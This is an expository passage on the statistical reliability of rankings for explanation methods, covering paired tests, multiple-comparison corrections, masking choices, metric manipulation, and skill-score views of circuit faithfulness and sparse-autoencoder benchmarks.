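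## Checking whether a ranking holds up

A ranking of explanation methods can change when a researcher samples different inputs, changes a setting of the metric or fixes a bug in the software. The effect of the inputs is the easiest to check, because it mostly requires statistics on scores the researcher already has.

### Comparing methods on the same inputs

Most methods do better on some inputs than on others, so a comparison of two methods should look at the difference between them on each input. Suppose methods A and B have these skill scores:

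| Input | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

A scored higher than B on every input, even though the two averages look the same with error bars of 0.12. The average difference is 11 times its standard error. This ratio is the t statistic of a paired t-test, and with five inputs, a value above 2.8 is significant at the usual 5% level.

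Overlapping spreads therefore don't show that two methods are equally good. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) introduce ERIG, a method related to Integrated Gradients that spreads importance more evenly where the gradients are noisy. Across three faithfulness metrics and six networks, they find that ERIG leads the strongest competing method by 0.44% on average. They call the methods comparable and note that the middle halves of the methods' scores overlap substantially, but the scores of A and B would overlap in the same way.

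The published averages are better evidence of a tie than of a lead for ERIG. ERIG beats the most similar method, IDGI, in 10 of the 18 combinations of network and metric, close to the 9 expected by chance. Its whole average lead comes from one result, a 16% lead on one metric with the network MobileNetV4. Over the other 17 results, ERIG is about 0.4% behind the strongest competing method.

### Luck in the random reference

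The standard error over inputs includes chance variation in the random reference only if each input gets its own draw. If all inputs share one random map, an unusually good or bad map shifts every skill score in the same direction, so the scores can agree closely even when they are all wrong.

If places 1 and 2 are the marked region in the four-place model, a random map's top two places include neither of them with probability 1/6, one with probability 2/3, and both with probability 1/6, giving a Relevance Rank Accuracy of 0, 0.50 or 1, respectively. If a researcher draws one map and uses it for 50 inputs, the reference score is the same for every input. A method that always scores 0.50 then has a skill of 0.50 if the reference score is 0, a skill of 0 if it is 0.50, and no defined skill if it is 1. In the first two cases, the standard error over inputs is zero.

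The general formulas for a raw difference from the reference show how much is missing. Write s² for the variance of the difference between inputs, v for the variance between random draws, and n for the number of inputs. If a lucky draw is equally lucky on every input, the squared standard error of the average difference is

(s² + v) / n with a separate draw for each input

s² / n + v with one draw for all inputs

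Adding inputs shrinks both terms in the first case but only one in the second. For 50 inputs, with s = 1 and a standard deviation of 1.18 across random orders (the value for the four-place model), the true standard error is 0.22 in the first case and 1.19 in the second. A researcher who calculated the standard error in the second case from the spread over inputs would report 0.14.

Averaging K shared random maps reduces the variance they contribute from v to v/K. Researchers can also measure this variance directly by repeating the comparison with new random maps and reporting how much the average skill varies. The variance matters mostly for claims that a method beats random, because methods scored against the same reference keep their order on each input.

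### IROF's t-tests against random removal

Rieger and Hansen used paired t-tests to judge metrics instead of explanation methods. They reasoned that a good metric should distinguish a real explanation from a random one with few images. They removed the top 10% of the segments, or an equal number of pixels, and compared the damage with that from random removal on the same images.

The table gives the t statistic and the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method were no better than random. The Saliency results come from 40 images. The Grad-CAM results come from an appendix, which gives the number of images as 50.

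| Metric | Saliency: t | Saliency: p | Grad-CAM: t | Grad-CAM: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IROF, black | 1.58 | 0.12 | 4.73 | 0.00003 |
| IROF, mean colour | 5.44 | 0.000004 | 7.81 | 0.000000002 |
| Pixel flipping, black | 1.92 | 0.06 | −1.75 | 0.09 |
| Pixel flipping, mean colour | 2.10 | 0.04 | 3.26 | 0.002 |
| Square regions (Samek and colleagues) | 2.77 | 0.009 | 3.32 | 0.002 |

Rieger and Hansen write that all the p-values for forty images are below 0.05, but two of the five, both from masking with black, are not. These two results don't prove that Saliency is no better than random under those metrics. The t statistic grows with the square root of the number of images, so if the average difference stayed the same, IROF with black masking would reach significance at about 64 images.

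The appendix also gives identical tables for SmoothGrad and Saliency, matching in all ten numbers, so at least one must be a copying error. Its p-values fit a sample of about 38 images, not 50. For example, a t-statistic of 5.00 would have a p-value of 0.000008 with 50 images, but the table gives 0.000014.

IROF with the mean colour still separates real explanations from random ones most clearly in every table. This doesn't necessarily make it the best metric, because a metric can be sensitive to the wrong thing. Grad-CAM's negative value means it did worse than random pixels, which fits the earlier finding that scattered masking makes a random reference look better than it is. If a method with scattered maps gets a very small p-value on a metric with this bias, the scattering may be the reason.

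### Many tests and uncertain ranks

Ten methods form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on ten metrics takes 450 tests. If all the methods were equally good, about 22 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and rejects at least as many false hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m for m tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit. For the five Saliency tests above, 0.000004 is below its limit of 0.01 and 0.009 is below 0.0125, but 0.04 is above 0.0167, so only two of the five metrics distinguish Saliency from random removal.

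Significance tests compare pairs, while readers usually want to know how far to trust a method's place in the ranking. Bootstrapping can estimate this:

1. Draw 50 inputs at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Average each method's scores over these inputs and rank the methods.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more, with new random references each time if the budget allows.
4. Report the range of ranks that contains the middle 95% of each method's results.

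Each round has to use the same resampled inputs for all the methods, or the benefit of pairing disappears. If A leads B by 0.02 and the difference has a standard error of 0.02, A will rank above B in about 84% of the rounds. In that case, it is fairer to report that A ranks "first or second" than to report that it ranks "first".

Ranking first is also weaker evidence when many methods are compared. With ten equally good methods and independent errors, the top method's average score will be about 1.5 standard errors above its true value by luck. Scoring the top two or three methods again on new inputs removes this bias.

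### How the masking value picks the winner

More inputs can't settle a disagreement between two versions of a metric, such as pixel flipping with two different masking values.

For a linear model, we can work out the best removal order for any masking value. Replacing feature i, with weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, by a masking value bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). A feature removed earlier stays removed in every later step, so its drop is added to the total more times. The best order therefore removes the features with the largest drops first.

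The table applies four kinds of masking to the four-place model. For noise, it uses the average value.

| What happens to a removed place | Drop for places 1 to 4 | Gradient: AOPC | Contribution: AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Lowered by 1 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Replaced by noise between 0 and 1 | 5, 1.5, 0.5, −2 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Noise between 0 and 1 added | −1, −1.5, −0.5, −2 | −3.0 | −2.3 |

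The last row contradicts the proof by Picard and colleagues that the gradient is optimal when the metric adds uniform noise to removed features. Noise between 0 and 1 raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so removing the features with the largest positive weights first raises the output fastest, and the gradient's order gets the worst possible score. The gradient is optimal when masking lowers every feature by the same amount, as in the second row. Their broader conclusion still holds despite this mistake, because the best order changes with the masking value.

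Their experiments show the same instability in real networks. They scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50 with 11 masking values, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The order of the methods depended heavily on the masking value under Deletion but hardly changed under Insertion, which starts from a fully masked image and restores the most important pixels first.

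Picard and colleagues argue that Insertion's stability comes from a flaw in the metric. By their measure of how far masked images are from real ones, about 80% of the Insertion score came from steps with highly unusual images, while about 80% of the Deletion score came from steps with fairly normal ones. A method scores well on Insertion mostly by quickly turning a strange image into one that the network can recognise. On a vision transformer, Insertion was less stable and Deletion was as unreliable as before.

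Picard and colleagues tested the symmetric relevance gain, which is Insertion minus Deletion, on 12 methods with 10 masking values and found that the ranking still depended on the masking value. They argue that Blücher and colleagues got more consistent rankings because they didn't test masking values that remove a lot of information.

Their own remedy is the masking image mentioned earlier, which they design for each network to activate as few features as possible. They start from the average strength of each spatial frequency in the training images and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear.

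The paper rejects using image generators to fill in the removed parts of an image because a generator can put back the evidence that the metric is meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the metric removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, so the network's output for "husky" barely drops even though the explanation correctly identified the snow as important.

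Picard and colleagues don't test whether their masking image makes rankings more consistent, which a researcher comparing methods would need to know. The optimisation may also miss the best image. The best image differs between networks, so a comparison between networks would use different masking images.

The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists strong dependence on the masking value as the main limitation of Insertion and Deletion. A researcher who repeats the comparison with several masking values, as suggested earlier, should report which method wins under each. (The twelve "baselines" that Myana and colleagues try are starting images for the explanation methods, not masking values.)

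### Choosing settings to get a result

Someone who knows how much the settings matter can choose them to favour a method. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) tested how much a method can be favoured using only settings common in the literature. They chose faithfulness metrics because these have at least three settings to adjust, whereas localisation metrics often have one or none.

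They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, on four image datasets. The metric was pixel flipping with the area under the curve, where lower is better. They varied three settings:

- the number of pixels removed at each step (three sizes)
- the masking value (normally distributed noise, uniform noise or a blurred version of the image)
- whether to normalise the explanation maps first.

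This makes 18 combinations. In one example on MNIST, switching from uniform noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first. LRP's score changed from 25.19 to 19.31, Saliency's from 20.23 to 22.96 and KernelSHAP's from 23.94 to 24.87.

For each method, Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the 18 combinations for settings that improved its score relative to the combined scores of the other two. The table shows which method came first under the ordinary settings and after each search.

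| Dataset | Ordinary settings | Search favouring LRP | Search favouring Saliency | Search favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

Any of the three methods could rank first on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. Saliency always ranked first on FashionMNIST and ImageNet, though its lead over KernelSHAP on ImageNet shrank from 3.0% to 0.6%. Manipulation is therefore a serious risk when methods have similar scores, but these results don't show that a researcher can get any ranking they want.

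Some of the changes in score were only changes of scale. The search favouring Saliency on MNIST multiplied all three scores by about 2.05, and the search favouring KernelSHAP multiplied them by about 0.48. This would happen if the metric added up the outputs over twice or half as many steps. A skill score would remove this effect, but not the effect of switching from noise to blurring, which changes the order of the methods.

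Skill scores also create new ways to manipulate a ranking, because the choice of reference explanation and perfect score affects how much each metric and each input counts in an average.

### Averaging ranks over the settings

As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the methods under every combination of settings, starting from 0 for the best, then divides each rank by the number of methods and averages the results. A method therefore has to do well under many settings to come first. They report overall values of 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for Saliency, which puts Saliency last.

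These values conflict with the scores in the same paper. On FashionMNIST, LRP has a mean rank of 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, so it should have come second under all 18 combinations. But under the ordinary settings its score is the worst of the three.

A common programming mistake would explain the numbers. Some sorting functions return the items' index numbers in sorted order, and a programmer can easily mistake these for the items' ranks. If the code numbers LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP as 0, 1 and 2, the list starts with 1 whenever Saliency comes first. Reading that 1 as LRP's rank gives LRP 1/3 each time.

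On this reading, Saliency came first under all 18 combinations on FashionMNIST and under 12 of 18 on MNIST. The reading also reproduces the published averages on MNIST. Saliency would then be the most resilient of the three methods on both datasets, although the procedure puts it last.

The procedure has weaknesses even when the ranks are correct. It multiplies the computing time by the number of combinations, and a method's rank depends on which other methods are compared. The researcher still chooses which settings to include, and can favour a method by including more settings that suit it. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier.

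A count of wins for each setting is often more informative than the average. On MNIST, it would show that LRP wins with blurring and Saliency wins with uniform noise, and readers could then decide which kind of masking makes more sense for black-and-white digits.

### Testing the metric with MetaQuantus

A ranking that survives all these checks can still come from a bad metric. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues built MetaQuantus (2023) to test metrics without knowing the correct explanation. It disturbs the input or the network's weights, once slightly and once severely, and checks how the metric reacts:

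| | Small disturbance | Severe disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for one explanation method | Should stay about the same | Should change |
| Ranks | Methods should keep their order | Disturbed explanations should rank below undisturbed ones |

Each of the four checks gives a value between 0 and 1, and their average measures the metric's reliability. A metric with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 would get 0.80. (The reliability scores quoted earlier for QGE come from this kind of test.)

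The test can expose an unreliable metric, but passing all four checks doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness, because a useless metric could pass them too. Suppose a metric ignores the explanation map and returns the network's confidence in its prediction, multiplied by a fixed number for each method, such as 0.9 for LRP and 0.8 for Saliency. A small disturbance would barely affect the confidence, so the scores and ranks would stay the same. A severe one would usually lower the confidence, and all the scores would fall.

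How a metric should react to severe disturbances is also debatable. If we scramble a network's weights, a good explanation method may still describe the scrambled network accurately. A metric that measures faithfulness should then give the new explanation a high score, but the test would count that score against the metric.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a small disturbance. Noise that hardly changes a photograph may change its explanation map a lot. If the metric's score then changes, the cause may be an unstable explanation method rather than an unreliable metric.

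### Models with known explanations

Software developers use unit tests, which check one small function at a time against a known answer. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanation methods. The researchers set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network does one simple thing and its correct attribution map can be worked out from how it was built.

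The tests include a plain weighted sum, features that cancel each other out, features for which zero is informative (such as heart rate), and logical rules. The table shows the average squared error of four methods, so lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Meaningful zeros | Logical "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
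| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |

All four methods explain the weighted sum correctly, but their results differ greatly on the rest. Input times gradient does badly on meaningful zeros for the same reason that it gave place 4 no importance in the four-place model. These are raw errors, so we can't compare them between columns. An all-zero map would be a natural reference for turning them into skill scores.

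The tests also uncovered a problem in Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no importance. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applies to the final probabilities, although DeepLIFT's inventors intended it for the class scores used to compute them. Applying the step to the class scores reduced the error to zero.

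The same faulty version had an error of only 0.002 on an ordinary trained network. A comparison that used only trained networks could easily have missed the bug, which might have lowered DeepLIFT's rank on another network for reasons unrelated to the method.

Known answers also rest on assumptions. Lee and colleagues derive the correct maps by replacing features with a fixed value, usually zero, and recording the effect. This choice determines in advance whether a correct map shows sensitivity or contribution. For the four-place model, the correct map would be the contribution map (6, 3, 1, 0). The gradient map (2, 3, 1, 4) would then have an average squared error of 8.0, even though it describes the model's sensitivity exactly.

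Handmade networks may also exaggerate some faults in explanation methods. On cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handmade networks but 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the handmade design concentrates the cancellation in a few neurons, whose gradients drop to zero, while a trained network spreads it over many.

The image tests are closer to real use, but the correct answers are less certain. When each shape appeared equally often on every background, three methods assigned about 95% of the importance to the shape for a convolutional network. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, that share fell to about half, because the network had learned to use the background. For a vision transformer, the share was only about 70% even with balanced backgrounds. Nobody knows how much the transformer used the background, so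 the lower share could be due to the explanation methods or to the network.

Researchers can use the same handmade models to test a metric. They score the correct map alongside several wrong ones, and the metric should rank the correct map first. If the contribution map is the correct one for the four-place model, AOPC passes this test when masking sets places to zero and fails when masking lowers them by one unit.

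### What to report so that others can recompute the scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. It covers the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature, the explanation method's starting input and settings, random seeds, known weaknesses, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. The checklist isn't an agreed standard, and it wasn't designed for skill scores.

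One example describes Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 in detail, including the 200 integration steps and the blurred starting image, and gives an Insertion score of 0.74. It doesn't give the metric's masking value or the score of a random order, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is better than chance.

For others to recompute skill scores, researchers also need to publish:

- each method's raw score, the reference score and the perfect score, for every input and metric
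- how they generated the reference, how many draws they averaged, whether inputs or methods shared the draws, and whether the map stayed fixed while the metric ran
- the metric's settings, such as the masking value, the number of features removed per step, the noise level and any scaling of the maps, along with the software version
- whether the perfect score is a theoretical optimum or an attainable limit, and how they found the limit
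- how they selected the inputs, whether they averaged before or after computing skill, and what they did when the formula divided by zero
- all the settings they tried, including those they left out of the final results.

The first item lets a reader replace the reference explanation without running the model again. If s is the skill against a reference score q_r, and q_p is the perfect score, the skill against a new reference score q_n is

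new skill = 1 − (1 − s) × (q_p − q_r) / (q_p − q_n)

In the skin lesion comparison, SmoothGrad had a skill score of 0.20 against random removal, which scored 19.2 out of 100. The Sobel filter scored 30.3, so SmoothGrad's skill score against it is 1 − 0.80 × 80.8 / 69.7 = 0.07, as in the earlier table.

The formula doesn't work on averages of skills. In the earlier example with two inputs, the method had raw scores of 1.0 and 0.2, reference scores of 2.0 and 0.1, and an average skill of −0.25. If a new reference scores 1.0 on both inputs, the correct average skill is 0.40, but applying the formula to the averages gives −0.31.

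The scores for every input are few enough to publish in a spreadsheet. Ten methods, ten metrics and 50 inputs give 5,000 raw scores, 500 averaged reference scores and at most 500 perfect scores.

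## Skill scores for explanations of language models' internals

Many researchers try to explain what happens between a language model's input and output, and they test their explanations by switching off or replacing parts of the model. Two of their standard measures are skill scores, although their papers don't use the term.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A language model predicts the next word by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim is enough to carry out a particular task. The most studied task is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Ben reached the station, Ben handed a ticket to", the model should continue with "Anna". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified what they believed was the circuit for this task in GPT-2, an early language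 model.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer of a language model. Single activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The encoder converts the layer's activations into tens of thousands of new values, called latents, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. The decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up a few fixed directions, one for each active latent. Researchers hope each latent stands for a single concept, such as legal terms.

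### Two skill scores under other names

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting the activations there so that they no longer carry information about the input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the circuit's faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated model) / (full model − ablated model)

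Each term is a measure of performance on the task, and the ablated model has no working components at all.

The corresponding measure for autoencoders is loss recovered. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and record the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, compare this with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

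loss recovered = (loss with autoencoder − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

Both formulas are the skill score with new labels. A third common measure, explained variance, is also a skill score.

| Measure | Raw score | Reference score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | Circuit's performance | Ablated model's performance | Full model's performance |
| Loss recovered | Loss with the reconstruction | Loss with ablated activations | Original loss |
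| Explained variance | Squared error of the reconstruction | Squared error of always guessing the mean | 0 |

The reference for explained variance is the equivalent of climatology in weather forecasting.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. If zeroing the activations gives a loss of 10, the autoencoder recovers (3.3 − 10) / (3.0 − 10) = 95.7% of the loss. If replacing them with their mean gives a loss of 5, it recovers (3.3 − 5) / (3.0 − 5) = 85%. A worse autoencoder with a loss of 3.6 would recover 91.4% and 70%. The two autoencoders differ by 4.3 points with zeros as the reference and 15 points with the mean, because a very bad reference brings skill scores close to 100%.

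### Choosing an ablation means choosing a reference

Zeroing is the simplest ablation, but zero has no special meaning for most activations, and such a state may never have occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on a different input, often a counterfactual one that resembles the original but has a different correct answer.

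The ablation method determines what level of performance counts as zero skill. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between inputs. On sentences about Anna and Ben, the ablated model may still predict that a name comes next, so the score gives a circuit no credit for that part of the task. Zero ablation removes this ability too, so the score can credit a circuit for restoring it.

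For loss recovered, the ablation affects only the reference score, so anyone who knows the three losses can switch to another reference without running the autoencoder again. For circuit faithfulness, the ablation also changes the circuit's raw score, because the ablated values overwrite everything outside the circuit. A score computed with one ablation therefore can't be converted into the score for another.

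A counterfactual ablation can make the reference adversarial, so that it favours the wrong answer. Suppose the full model favours "Anna" over "Ben" by 4 units, and the mean-ablated model has no preference, which is a score of 0. If every component instead takes its activation from a sentence where the answer is "Ben", the ablated model favours "Ben" by 4 units, which is a score of −4. A circuit with no preference between the names then has a faithfulness of 0 under mean ablation and (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5 under counterfactual ablation.

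### The circuit that scored 87%

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much such choices can change a published result. Wang and colleagues had reported that their GPT-2 circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name. They divided the circuit's preference by the full model's without subtracting an ablated model's score, so their implicit reference was a model with no preference.

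Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the ablations respected the word positions specified in the circuit. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every word position than when respecting the specified positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different procedure, so the same circuit could have received seven different scores.

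The percentages also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues had averaged the preferences over all sentences and then divided. Dividing for each sentence first gave substantially higher percentages, including outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, which can occur when the full model has almost no preference on a sentence.

The ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny model with hand-built weights, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its components depends on each character's position. Zeroing the connection that carries this information breaks the model, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling the connection leaves the model working, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search algorithms had appeared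 to miss part of the true circuit, but all three found it perfectly once the search and the reference circuit were based on the same ablation.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a task is fully defined only once the ablation is specified, and they don't recommend one ablation for all purposes.

### How MIB compares circuits

MIB removes some of this freedom by giving each test input a fixed counterfactual partner. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions, and runs them on up to four language models. To avoid judging a method by one circuit of arbitrary size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. They then compute two areas:

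- The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and it rewards circuits that outperform the full model.
- The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Its best value is 0, and it penalises circuits that do better than the full model as well as those that do worse.

Neither area is a skill score, although each point on the curve is one. Mueller and colleagues point out that they can't predict the best and worst areas for a realistic network. However, they include random circuits, built by giving connections random importance values, and average the results over three draws. These circuits have distances of 0.68 to 0.75. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size short of the full model would get 0.75, so a random half of the connections recovers almost nothing.

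The random circuits can serve as the reference for a second skill score, 1 − distance / random distance. The table shows this score for indirect object identification on two models and for the harder science questions on Llama-3.1.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Same, averaged along a path | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
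| Node attribution patching | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Information flow routes | 0.44 | −0.12 | −0.03 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the result would change if a connection (edge) or a whole component (node) took its counterfactual activation. The method in the second row applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to the same estimate. Information flow routes makes no intervention and keeps connections whose two ends have similar activations. It beats random circuits in most cases, as Mueller and colleagues write, but does worse than them in three of the eleven combinations of task and model.

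A method can score highly without finding small circuits, because circuits with up to 10% of the connections get only a tenth of the measure's total weight. A method that recovers nothing at 10% and everything from 20% onwards would have a distance of about 0.15 and a skill score of 0.80. The curve itself is more useful to a researcher looking for a circuit small enough to understand.

Methods also score higher on the benchmark when they use the same ablation as the metric. On GPT-2, edge attribution patching has a skill of 0.96 when it searches with counterfactual activations and 0.61 with mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the metric uses counterfactual ablation.

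The advantage disappears on a model trained to contain a known circuit. The score here is how often a method ranks a true circuit connection above a false one, which random guessing does half the time. The version with means gets 0.78 and the version with counterfactuals 0.73. Exact activation patching, which measures each connection's effect instead of estimating it, gets only 0.28 despite a nearly perfect distance of 0.02 on GPT-2. This is one small model, but the result suggests that a method can score high on faithfulness without finding the right connections.

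### Plain neurons as a reference

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The method selects part of the activations as the variable's location. The benchmark then copies that part from the model's run on one input into its run on another and checks whether the model's answer changes as it would if that part stored the variable.

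The simplest reference selects from the raw activations, or neurons. On the easier science questions, selecting neurons gave the expected answer 82% of the time for the answer variable in Google's Gemma-2, averaged over layers. Sparse autoencoder latents scored 70%, a skill of (70 − 82) / (100 − 82) = −0.67. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from training examples of the variable, scored 88%, a skill of 0.33. For the position variable, the skill was −0.24 for the autoencoder and 0.35 for distributed alignment search.

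Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. The later competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) partly supports this view. Entrants improved results on circuit localisation by combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects, and on variable localisation by using nonlinear methods. These improvements are on MIB's own measures, which still depend on its choice of counterfactuals.

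### SAEBench and the noise in its metrics

SAEBench scores more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics. Loss recovered is only one of them, because Karvonen and colleagues regard good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. They give the extreme example of an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. Its latents would explain nothing, even though it could reconstruct every activation perfectly by memorising each one.

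The other metrics include:

- Automated interpretability: one language model describes a latent from examples, and a judge model uses the description to predict which texts activate it.
- Sparse probing: a simple classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from only a few latents.
- RAVEL: an edit to the latents should change one fact (Paris is in Japan) and leave others alone (people there speak French). The score averages success on the two halves.
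- Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation: removing the latents for one concept should affect a classifier for that concept and not classifiers for others.

The design that scores best on reconstruction can differ from the one that scores best on the other metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of latents to work on their own, did slightly worse on reconstruction but best on five of the eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues concede that simpler methods outperform autoencoders on several of the tasks, but they keep these tasks because no single metric covers everything users care about.

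Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, tested the metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
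| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin also found that when 500 latents were removed, autoencoders' scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell over the course of training. A fully trained autoencoder would therefore have negative skill on these metrics if an early version of it were the reference. Chanin advises against using either metric. Both were among the metrics on which Matryoshka autoencoders did best.

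When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, each trained with three seeds, only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other metrics, a different autoencoder scored best with each seed. The metrics' rankings of these four had an average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four autoencoders of very different kinds. Averaging several metrics would therefore do little to show which of several similar autoencoders is best.

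### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

An untrained model can do well on automated interpretability, even though it appears to measure what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a further control, they gave the trained models random noise in place of each word.

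For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions identified the words that activated each latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the scores for the noise control stayed near chance. The trained model's autoencoders therefore have substantial skill relative to the noise control, but little or none on this metric relative to a random transformer.

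Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison. A random transformer predicts so badly that ablating its activations hardly matters, so the perfect score and the reference score nearly coincide. (Heap and colleagues also describe loss recovered as the increase in loss from the autoencoder divided by the increase from zeroing. Taken literally, that is the share lost, which would be 4% in the earlier example instead of 96%.)

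Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the result comes from the text itself. Most words and concepts are rare, and a random network may preserve or even strengthen that sparse structure, which an autoencoder can then find. The explanations may accurately describe a network that does very little. The same difficulty arises when an untrained model serves as the reference for attribution maps.

They found a difference between trained and random models that the interpretability score missed, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as latents for abstract concepts should, while most latents in random models kept responding to one word or a few. This variety can't replace the interpretability score, though, because it was also high for the noise control.

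Other results favour the autoencoders more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their own smaller models. In chess models, a 2024 study found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that important chess concepts needn't be rare in the way words are, so the result may not carry over to language.

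### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and put the randomness into the autoencoder. They built three references:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
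- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each latent are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

According to the paper's summary, these references match fully trained autoencoders, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing with RAVEL. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single reference did this well on all three measures.

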